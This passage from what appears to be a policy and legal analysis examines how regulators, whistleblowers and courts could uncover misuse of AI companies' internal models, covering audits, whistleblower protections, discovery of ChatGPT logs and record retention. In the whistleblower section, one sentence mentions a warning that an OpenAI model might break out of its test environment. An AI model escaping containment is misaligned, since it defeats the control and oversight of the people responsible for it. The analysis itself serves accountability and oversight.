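The EU has the strongest power on paper, but only Illinois requires an audit every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A regime with both, which neither the EU nor either state has now, would be considerably better than one with only one of them. In the test case, a routine audit might find the unexplained access, and a regulator with a right to the log could then read the sessions without the company's permission.

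None of the three regimes requires a company to keep a complete log of what its staff do. An authority with strong powers to obtain records could still find that the company had never created them, or had deleted them on a normal schedule.

### Cost, competence and secrets

Critics object to the cost of audits. A $3 million annual audit would cost a company at the $500 million threshold a noticeable 0.6 percent of its revenue, but it would cost Anthropic less than 0.01 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Smaller developers are exempt, so the direct cost seems a weak objection. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering the laws.

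Few firms understand both access controls and the training of frontier models, so it is unclear whether anyone is competent to do the work. Illinois lets an auditor contract outside experts, which helps, but it solves the problem only if there are enough experts, and many of the best work for the developers. Regulators have the same difficulty, since DIGIT must compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

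Companies also worry that inspectors will leak their secrets, since a complete usage log would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. Illinois lets companies keep documents on their premises and exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from its freedom of information law. New York limits who in the office can see internal-use reports, and EU officials have a legal duty of confidentiality. The two states reduce the risk of leaks mainly by never receiving the sensitive material, which leaves their officials less able to check anything.

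In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then notice if a company described its internal use differently in two states, but they would also have to protect copies in more places.

### Conflicting duties

Lawyers disagree about how badly the laws conflict. The Paypers stresses that the requirements differ, given New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's audit. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised and, taken together, a de facto national standard. The second view seems more accurate for companies' internal use of models. The state laws have nearly identical definitions, no state forbids anything that another requires, and a company that reports within 72 hours also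 meets California's 15-day deadline.

The EU differs more because it defines incidents more broadly and has its own list of duties. A company still needs only one internal process to send each event to the right authorities. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report format, which suggests that the paperwork, at least, is manageable.

### Federal pre-emption and the bills in Congress

The federal government poses the more serious threat to the state laws. Days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and on withholding federal broadband money, according to IAPP. Its supporters argue that fifty sets of rules would burden an industry of national importance, and that model safety is a national question.

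But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress has to override it. State politicians of both parties have been willing to legislate. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

New York's office can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. Illinois can accept federal compliance in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in the act. The White House Accord would not qualify because it has no incident-reporting duty, and a statute that made its four commitments law would need to add one before companies could use it to satisfy Illinois.

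The FRONTIER Act includes many of the Accord's ideas, but Congress has not passed it. An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would go further on access by letting the Department of Energy require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights for evaluation. Kwon and Casper's list of these materials does not include usage logs. They found that the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore keep its strongest model for its own staff, ignore its duty to join the evaluation programme, and not be caught until a whistleblower came forward or the company released the model.

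## Whistleblower channels at AI companies

Even a regulator with strong powers to obtain records needs to know that there is something to look for, and often only a whistleblower can tell it. In the hypothetical test case, the administrator could delete every entry in the log, but he would still remember setting up the chief executive's access. He could also describe what no log entry contains, such as whether the chief executive gave a reason or asked him to keep the account off the list of users.

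An intact log is better evidence of what the chief executive asked than the administrator's account. A witness may misremember, hold a grudge or know only part of the story, and the administrator may never have read the sessions. But if the administrator went to a regulator in the fourth week, officials would know which log to demand while most of it still existed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

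Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to employees' equity, that it embarrassed him, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within about a week of the first article, the company told former employees it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press for these changes and say the law offered little protection.

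In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after every other route had failed.

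The next month, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI made staff give up their right to rewards for tips to the agency and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids any company, listed or not, from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees waive such rewards. The SEC rarely says whether it is investigating a company, so the public cannot tell how far it pursued the complaint.

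OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that OpenAI was still the only leading developer to have published its whole whistleblowing policy.

Even with better contracts, companies and former staff can still dispute the reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff notice this.

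### State law

California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, whether to a government agency or to a person with authority inside the company. LawAI, a legal research group, calls it the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. It does not protect employees who report something dangerous but legal.

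SB 53 protects reports of some dangers that break no law, but it covers fewer people. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. A safety researcher would qualify, but an account administrator or the chief executive's assistant probably would not, though either might be the only witness.

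A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. It must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person.

New York's general statute also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. But the test case involves a threat to officials' independence, which is hard to describe as a danger to health or safety.

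### Securities law

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the law could cover staff at listed companies with AI products. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company listed, and staff at Alphabet and Meta already had it.

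In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protection to employees of private contractors that work for listed companies. The case concerned a private firm that managed listed mutual funds, which had no employees of their own. OpenAI supplies listed companies, so the ruling might protect its employees if they reported fraud on a listed customer's shareholders. It would probably not protect them if they reported misconduct at OpenAI unrelated to such a customer.

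The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when a tip to the SEC leads to penalties above $1 million. It also protects them from retaliation, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee dismissed after reporting a concern only to a director is therefore not covered.

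Both laws could protect an employee who reported that a publicly traded developer had secretly exempted its chief executive from monitoring that it had described to investors. If the company had said nothing about monitoring, the same exemption would probably not be a securities matter.

### European law

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety and data protection. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Whistleblowers may also report directly to the authorities.

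Since August 2026, the AI Act has extended the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the act. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting breaches to its AI Office. People can report anonymously, in any EU language, and exchange messages with officials afterwards. An administrator in San Francisco could use the tool too, but the directive might not protect him from his employer, because it works through the employment laws of EU countries.

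The directive also protects the gathering of evidence more broadly than American law does. A person who reports under it is not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Since 2016, a US federal statute has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

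These rules matter more for a report about one executive than for a general warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He could say this without any confidential documents. To report the executive, the administrator would need to show somebody the access records, and copying them might give the company grounds to sue the administrator.

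### The proposed federal protection

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. The bill would protect people who report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

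Federal law has long used the standard of danger to protect government employees, and courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak, according to Sayidali and colleagues. This standard is much easier to meet than SB 53's, which protects a report about danger only if the danger meets that law's definition of a catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who warned the government, before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment. It is unclear whether present law would protect that employee.

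The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, supports it but notes that it covers no one else. The bill protects reports made inside the company as well as to regulators or Congress, as long as the person had a reasonable belief, even if it later proves wrong. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, go to federal court, and win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector*. Employers could not use a contract or compulsory arbitration to take these rights away. The bill does not offer whistleblowers financial rewards like those the SEC pays.

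The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has plenty of support but has not become law. Senator Grassley's office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to back it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

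The amendment's chances depend on the final text of the defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders expected to release that text in early December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe them as eager to investigate AI companies. Three of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats, so a new version seems likely.

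### Misuse that breaks no listed law

Pressuring officials can be legal or illegal, depending on the method. Using threats to obstruct a proceeding before a government agency is a federal crime. But a chief executive may lawfully read an official's public financial disclosures, complain to the official's superior or fund a campaign against the agency's budget. For most of the six weeks in the test case, the chief executive only makes plans. If the administrator reports him during that time, the company could argue, perhaps successfully, that nobody has broken any law.

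The table shows how far each law would protect the administrator if he reported the chief executive during those weeks, assuming he had seen some of the sessions.

| Law | What he must report | Would it protect him? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | A violation of law | Only if he reasonably believes that the plans already break one |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | Probably not, since he has no safety role |
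| New York's general statute | A violation, or a danger to public health or safety | Probably not, and only if he works in New York |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Only if the company is listed and has misled investors |
| Dodd-Frank | A securities violation, to the SEC | Only if the company has misled investors |
| EU directive | A breach of EU law in a listed field | Perhaps, if he works in Europe and the files hold officials' private data |
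| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | A breach of federal law, or an unaddressed danger to public safety, health or national security | Perhaps, if he can show such a danger |

Even the proposed federal law might not protect an employee who reports the corruption of a regulator. Corrupting one that oversees dangerous technology could endanger national security, but the word "specific" in the bill could lead a court to ask what harm would follow and to whom. Congress could remove most of this doubt by adding a category such as the use of an AI system to coerce or deceive public officials. A broader category, such as any serious abuse of power, would cover more cases but would also let an employee claim protection in an ordinary dispute with a manager.

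Companies can do more here than legislators, because they can promise to protect reports about conduct that is legal but breaks company policy. If a written policy forbade anyone to use an unrestricted model without a recorded research purpose, the administrator could report an obvious violation without having to decide whether the plans amounted to a crime. If the company published the same rule in its SB 53 framework, breaking it could also violate state law, and California's general statute would then protect him for reporting it.

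### Who hears a complaint about the chief executive

An employee with a concern can usually take it to a manager, the human resources, legal or compliance department, or a hotline. At Google, Meta and OpenAI, these departments ultimately report to the chief executive. A hotline run by an outside firm helps hide the caller's name, but if the firm sends its reports to the company's top lawyer, a complaint about the chief executive still reaches one of his subordinates.

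| Developer | Published arrangements | Effect on a report about the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A hotline, a published policy on raising concerns, and a safety committee on the non-profit's board | The committee is separate from management, but someone has to send it the report |
| Anthropic | Anonymous reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under the October 2024 version | These go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive |
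| Google and Meta | A code of conduct, a helpline, and an audit committee for accounting complaints | The committee has to receive only complaints about accounts and auditing |
| xAI | A 2025 risk framework that mentions employees' freedom to warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety | An employee can go outside the company, but only about an imminent threat |

Anthropic's 2024 policy makes a sensible exception for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct, which go to one or more directors. The company could extend this to reports about the chief executive by adding one sentence. But the policy covers breaches of Anthropic's rules on catastrophic risk, so an executive's plan to pressure officials might fall outside the channel.

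SB 53 comes closest to a rule for this situation, because it lets a company withhold the quarterly reports from the accused officer. But it does not specify who should investigate, and it does not stop a subordinate from warning the chief executive informally. Under a better arrangement, the outside firm would send any report that names a senior executive straight to an independent director, who could hire a lawyer without asking management. The company's own staff would learn of the report only when the director decided to tell them.

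Directors also have to want the information. Concerns about Jack Teixeira stayed inside his unit, and OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed their staff's warnings because they wanted to keep releases on schedule, according to Lau and colleagues. SB 53's monthly updates give whistleblowers some sign of whether anyone is investigating. If nothing has happened after two months, they can go to the attorney general.

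### Records that reveal the whistleblower

A company can use the same detailed records that could expose an executive's misconduct to identify the employee who reports it. In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff had used a special version of ChatGPT to look for employees who leaked to the press. Staff gave it the text of a news article, and it searched internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails for people who could have known the article's contents. Later accounts in other outlets mostly repeat The Information's report, so they do not independently confirm it.

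A company has good reasons to look for leaks, since a stolen research plan could be worth a great deal to a competitor. But the same search would find someone who had warned a journalist about a danger, or whose report to a regulator had come back to the company. Each detail in a report narrows the field:

possible sources = staff × share who opened one document × share of those who opened another

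Suppose a whistleblower's report relied on two documents. If 5 percent of 5,000 staff had opened the first, and 4 percent of those had also opened the second, only 10 people would have opened both, few enough for a security team to interview in a day.

An employee who asks the company's internal model whether the law protects whistleblowers also leaves a record in its logs, which could help the company identify them if a report arrives a week later. Using a personal device and talking to a lawyer first can help them stay anonymous.

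The administrator in the test case is even harder to protect. Only he and the chief executive know about the access, so any report of it identifies him, even if the hotline hides his name. A company could protect people in his position by letting more staff see the list of who can use its unrestricted models. If 300 people could open that list, a complaint that the chief executive is on it might have come from any of them.

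Executives have misused security staff to find whistleblowers before. In 2016 Barclays, a British bank, received anonymous letters criticising a senior hire and the role of its chief executive, Jes Staley, in the hiring. Staley asked the bank's security team to identify the author, but it failed. The board learned of the attempt in early 2017, after an employee raised it. In 2018 British regulators fined Staley £642,430, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. Staley kept his job until 2021. An AI company's security team could now search far more records than Barclays had, and much faster.

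American law does little to limit a company's search for a whistleblower. Most whistleblower laws protect people only after an employer retaliates, though the SEC's rule against impeding reports could apply if a company searched for someone who had gone to the SEC. The EU directive is stricter. Without the person's consent, a company generally may not reveal their identity beyond the staff authorised to handle the report, and EU countries must penalise companies that do.

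An AI company could adopt similar limits for its own logs. It could require a lawyer who answers to the board to approve any search for the source of a disclosure, forbid searches for people who have reported to a regulator or a director, and keep a record of each search that the security team cannot delete. An executive accused in a report should have no say in whether the company looks for its author. Companies could copy the rule in President Obama's order on classified networks, which forbids agencies to use their monitoring against lawful whistleblowers. They could still investigate the theft of weights or code, but the lawyer would have to judge whether an employee took confidential files to prove misconduct or to sell them.

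## Court orders to preserve and hand over AI company records

Someone who sues an AI company can get confidential files through a court, without the legal risk an employee takes by copying them to prove misconduct. American judges can order a company to stop deleting records and to hand them over, including records made by its executives. The best-known orders of this kind against an AI company concern ChatGPT customers' conversations, but the same rules apply to what staff ask the company's models.

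### The duty to keep records

Before a US federal trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery. Courts impose a duty to preserve that evidence, which begins once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. This may be months before anyone files one, and a letter from an injured person's lawyer usually triggers it. The company must then take reasonable steps to keep records that are likely to matter to the case, and it may have to switch off software that deletes them on a schedule.

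Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic records, took its present form in 2015. Until then, federal courts had disagreed about whether a judge could tell jurors to assume that evidence a company lost through carelessness would have hurt its case. The drafting committee decided against allowing this because a careless company may just as easily have lost evidence that would have helped it, according to its notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. The harshest penalties now require proof that the company meant to keep the evidence from its opponent.

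| What happened to the records | What a judge can do |
|---|---|
| The company deleted them before a lawsuit was foreseeable | Nothing under Rule 37(e) |
| They disappeared later, despite reasonable steps to keep them | Nothing under Rule 37(e) |
| The company failed to take reasonable steps, but another copy exists | Order the company to produce the copy |
| The company failed to take reasonable steps, no copy exists, and the loss hurts the other side | Repair the harm and no more, for example by barring some of the company's own evidence |
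| The company failed to keep them because it wanted to deprive the other side of them | Presume they were unfavourable, tell the jury it may or must do so, or decide the case against the company |

The first row would probably decide the hypothetical test case. Suppose the chief executive's sessions ran from 4 January to 14 February 2027. In June an official works out that somebody has compiled a file on him, and on 1 July his lawyer writes to the company. If the company deletes sessions after 30 days, it deleted the last one on 16 March. The official could argue that the duty to preserve them began in January, because the chief executive knew what he was planning and courts usually treat a company as knowing what its chief executive knows. But the chief executive could have planned to pressure the official without expecting a lawsuit, and the official would have to prove the plan without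 the sessions.

The last row would apply if sessions had survived until July and the administrator had then deleted them on the chief executive's orders. The official might win his case, but neither he nor the public would learn what the sessions contained.

### What the other side can demand

A party to a lawsuit can ask its opponent for documents and data in the opponent's "possession, custody, or control" under *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*. The request must describe the material with reasonable particularity, and the opponent normally has 30 days to respond. The material must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the request must be proportional. To judge proportionality, courts consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs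 the benefit.

These tests are fairly favorable to an individual who sues an AI company. According to the committee's notes, in some cases one side holds nearly all the information, and the burden of discovery then falls more heavily on that side, "and properly so". The committee also wrote that a case can be important even when little money is at stake.

### The New York Times and ChatGPT's logs

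The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models without permission. A federal court in Manhattan now handles that suit along with others by newspapers and authors. The news publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, its stored conversations with customers, and in January 2025 they told the court that OpenAI might be deleting some of them. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, the court at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, and asked whether the company could anonymise the chats that customers wanted deleted or store them separately.

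On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles preliminary disputes in the case, went further and ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. Three days later, in an *Order*, she declined to reconsider but left OpenAI free to ask again. OpenAI objected to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the "sweeping, unprecedented" order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people with no evidence to justify it.

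Stein left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some customers would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That seems a weak reason for keeping everyone's chats, since people also delete chats about illnesses and divorces. A better reason is that nobody can recover chats once they are deleted, and a judge can still bar access to them later if they are saved.

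In October 2025 the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save new chats. Their *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) set the end date as 26 September, about four and a half months after the duty began. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving the output of certain agreed accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

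### Twenty million conversations

The publishers were not entitled to read the logs just because OpenAI had kept them. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, they first asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, which it said was 0.5 percent of its logs, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI went back on this and proposed to search the sample by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected the proposal in November, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

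The judges had to decide whether conversations that contained none of the plaintiffs' writing were relevant. OpenAI relies on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent and depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. Wang reasoned that such conversations are relevant to that defence because they can show whether people use ChatGPT in place of the originals.

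OpenAI also objected on privacy grounds. It said that each log was a whole conversation, and compared handing one over to letting someone listen to an entire private discussion instead of a five-second clip. Stein accepted that customers had "sincere" privacy interests but thought they were protected well enough because the sample was a small part of the whole, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the lawyers could do with the material. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein answered that ChatGPT's customers had submitted their words voluntarily. *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance*, a French account that draws on Bloomberg, gives two more of his reasons, that OpenAI legally owns the logs and that a court need not choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

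Removing names does not fully protect people who describe their own lives in a chat, so the customers' privacy depends a good deal on whether the lawyers obey the protective order. Customers also had little say, because the company and the publishers did most of the arguing.

The parties are still fighting over the logs. In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its search tools, and opposed a penalty that could bar it from relying on the 20 million conversations (Moreno 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). Whoever is right, the dispute shows how much a party seeking records depends on its opponent's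 description of its own systems.

Stein has not yet ruled on the main question, fair use. Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for that ruling. The Trump administration supports OpenAI on fair use. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the court dismissed some of the claims in August.

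### From customers' conversations to staff records

The publishers asked for customers' conversations, and the orders do not cover what OpenAI's engineers or executives ask its unreleased models. But discovery rules apply equally to customer and staff data, so the company must keep and produce its log of staff use if a claim makes it relevant.

OpenAI's objections would be weaker for such a log. Employees use the company's systems for its work, so they have less reason than customers to expect privacy. Stein's point about who owns the logs applies at least as well. The burden would also be far smaller. In the test case, the official could ask for one person's sessions with one model over six weeks, a total of 1,500 requests.

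The safeguards would have to be different in the official's case, which would depend entirely on who had made the requests. Removing names protected ChatGPT's customers without spoiling the evidence because the publishers cared only about the chatbot's answers. A random sample would not help the official much either, since 0.5 percent of 1,500 requests is seven or eight. The judge would have to order the company to hand over all the records from a named person's account, and protect research secrets by limiting who could read them.

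The requests already extend to staff messages in the Times case. In internal records that became public in September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). The publishers are trying to prove this harm.

### Executives' journals and messages in Musk v. OpenAI

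Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the charity he helped fund. The case made public Brockman's personal work journals and text messages between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg about OpenAI, their common competitor, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Ilya Sutskever also testified about the 52-page memo on Altman. At the trial, Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with Mira Murati's testimony that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*).

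Seniority did not protect these people from discovery. In practice it makes discovery more likely, because a case about a company's intentions depends on what its leaders wrote and said. The journals also show that discovery can cover an executive's private writing as well as the company's own systems. A banker who texted on his own phone kept those texts out of his employer's archive, but if somebody sued him personally, he would have to produce any relevant ones he still had.

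On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed those claims. Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust part of the case remained unresolved. He is right that nobody ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had acted lawfully, so the public has their notes and messages without a judgment on what they prove.

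He also runs a competitor and could pay for years of litigation, which would be hard for an official whom a chief executive had chosen partly because the official was in debt.

### How good courts are as reviewers

A court has stronger powers over a company's records than almost any other reviewer has. If a company disobeys an order to produce its log, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved, stop the company from defending a claim, hold it in contempt or enter judgment against it. These powers expressly cover disobedience by the company's officers and directors. The company does not choose, pay or reappoint the judge.

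The opposing party's lawyers and experts, rather than the judge, usually read the log. They have a strong incentive to examine the chief executive's account closely, an incentive that a security team or hired evaluator may lack.

Courts get to this evidence late. Wang's preservation order came about seventeen months after the Times sued, and it covered only deletions from then on. Musk's case went to trial eight years after he left OpenAI. Evidence that arrives this late might bring compensation to an official under pressure from the chief executive, but it would not stop the pressure.

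Courts also act only when somebody brings a claim, and a weak claim may never lead to discovery. In June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)). Someone who cannot yet sue may ask a judge to take a witness's testimony early, but the petition must set out the facts that the testimony would establish, which the official in the test case would not know. Shareholders can demand some company records before suing, but Delaware's list of those records does not normally include logs. Prosecutors are better placed because a grand jury can demand records before anyone is charged, but they also need a reason to start an investigation.

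Much of the evidence produced in discovery stays secret. A judge can restrict trade secrets to named people and can seal documents. The public learned of Turley's message because the court unsealed it. If the parties settle first, as Meta's directors and shareholders did the day after their trial opened, the public may never see the remaining evidence.

Legal privilege also keeps some records from the opponent. It protects confidential communications with lawyers made to get legal advice, and a related rule usually protects material prepared for a lawsuit. A company that withholds records on these grounds must describe them well enough for the other side to challenge the claim. An ordinary usage log should not qualify, since software writes it whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. A law firm's report on the log might qualify, so a company could have to hand over the six weeks of sessions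 but keep its lawyers' conclusions about them private. OpenAI similarly published only a summary of its outside lawyers' review.

### The incentive to keep fewer records

A company's opponents in a lawsuit may one day read any records it keeps. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) warns companies that build or use AI of "the risk of expansive preservation demands". A log of staff sessions might show that an engineer described a danger months before an accident. If the company had routinely deleted the log before anyone could foresee a lawsuit, it would have no log to hand over and would face no penalty under Rule 37(e).

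Google acted on this incentive. In 2008, when it expected antitrust scrutiny, its managers warned staff to be careful what they wrote and made "off the record" the default for internal chat, which deleted messages within about a day. Google left the setting largely to employees even after lawsuits began. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had meant to keep chats out of a case brought by the games company Epic, and he let the jury assume that the missing messages were unfavourable to Google. The jury found against Google. The penalty concerned only chats that Google had a duty to keep, and it was lawful in 2008 to delete messages about matters on which nobody was likely to sue.

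Companies also have reasons to keep records. They need logs to investigate thefts and fix faults, and an innocent executive may need them to prove what he did. Anthropic's goal of keeping comprehensive records shows that a developer can decide the benefits are worth the risk. These reasons are weakest for the accounts of senior people, who can ask for an exemption and whose words do the most damage in court. The 2015 rule also weakened one incentive to keep records, the fear of severe sanctions. The committee limited the sanctions partly because it worried that this fear was making companies spend too much on preservation.

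A law that fixed what companies must keep, and for how long, would largely remove the choice. The length of time matters a great deal. A session from the test case is available to a court only if

days the company keeps it ≥ days from the session until the duty to preserve begins

If the duty to preserve records began with the lawyer's letter of 1 July, records of the first session would have to last 178 days to be covered, and records of the final session 137 days.

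| How long the company keeps sessions | What is left on 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Nothing |
| 90 days | Nothing |
| 150 days | The last two weeks of sessions |
| 6 months | All six weeks |

Securities firms must already keep records for fixed periods of three or five years. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it would not normally cover a chief executive's conversations with a chatbot. None of the American state laws on frontier AI sets a retention period for records of staff sessions.

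A fixed retention period would also make it easier for judges to impose penalties. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in Judicature, explains that if a company knew of a separate duty to keep records and usually obeyed it, a judge may infer that it broke the duty on purpose. If the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff, that may help show that a lawsuit was foreseeable. The drafting committee cautions that a breach of a separate duty does not by itself prove intent or foreseeability. The committee counts a company's own retention policy among these duties, which gives lawyers another reason to advise companies against voluntarily promising to keep logs.

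Storing the records would cost little. The company's 5,000 staff might use 65 billion tokens in six months, which would take up roughly 260 gigabytes as plain text and fit on a laptop, although agents could use many times more. Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, because a long archive of what people typed can leak, and managers can search it to find critics. Legislators could limit both dangers by applying the duty only to models that the public cannot use, restricting who may open the archive, and requiring deletion at the end of the period unless a lawsuit or investigation is under way.
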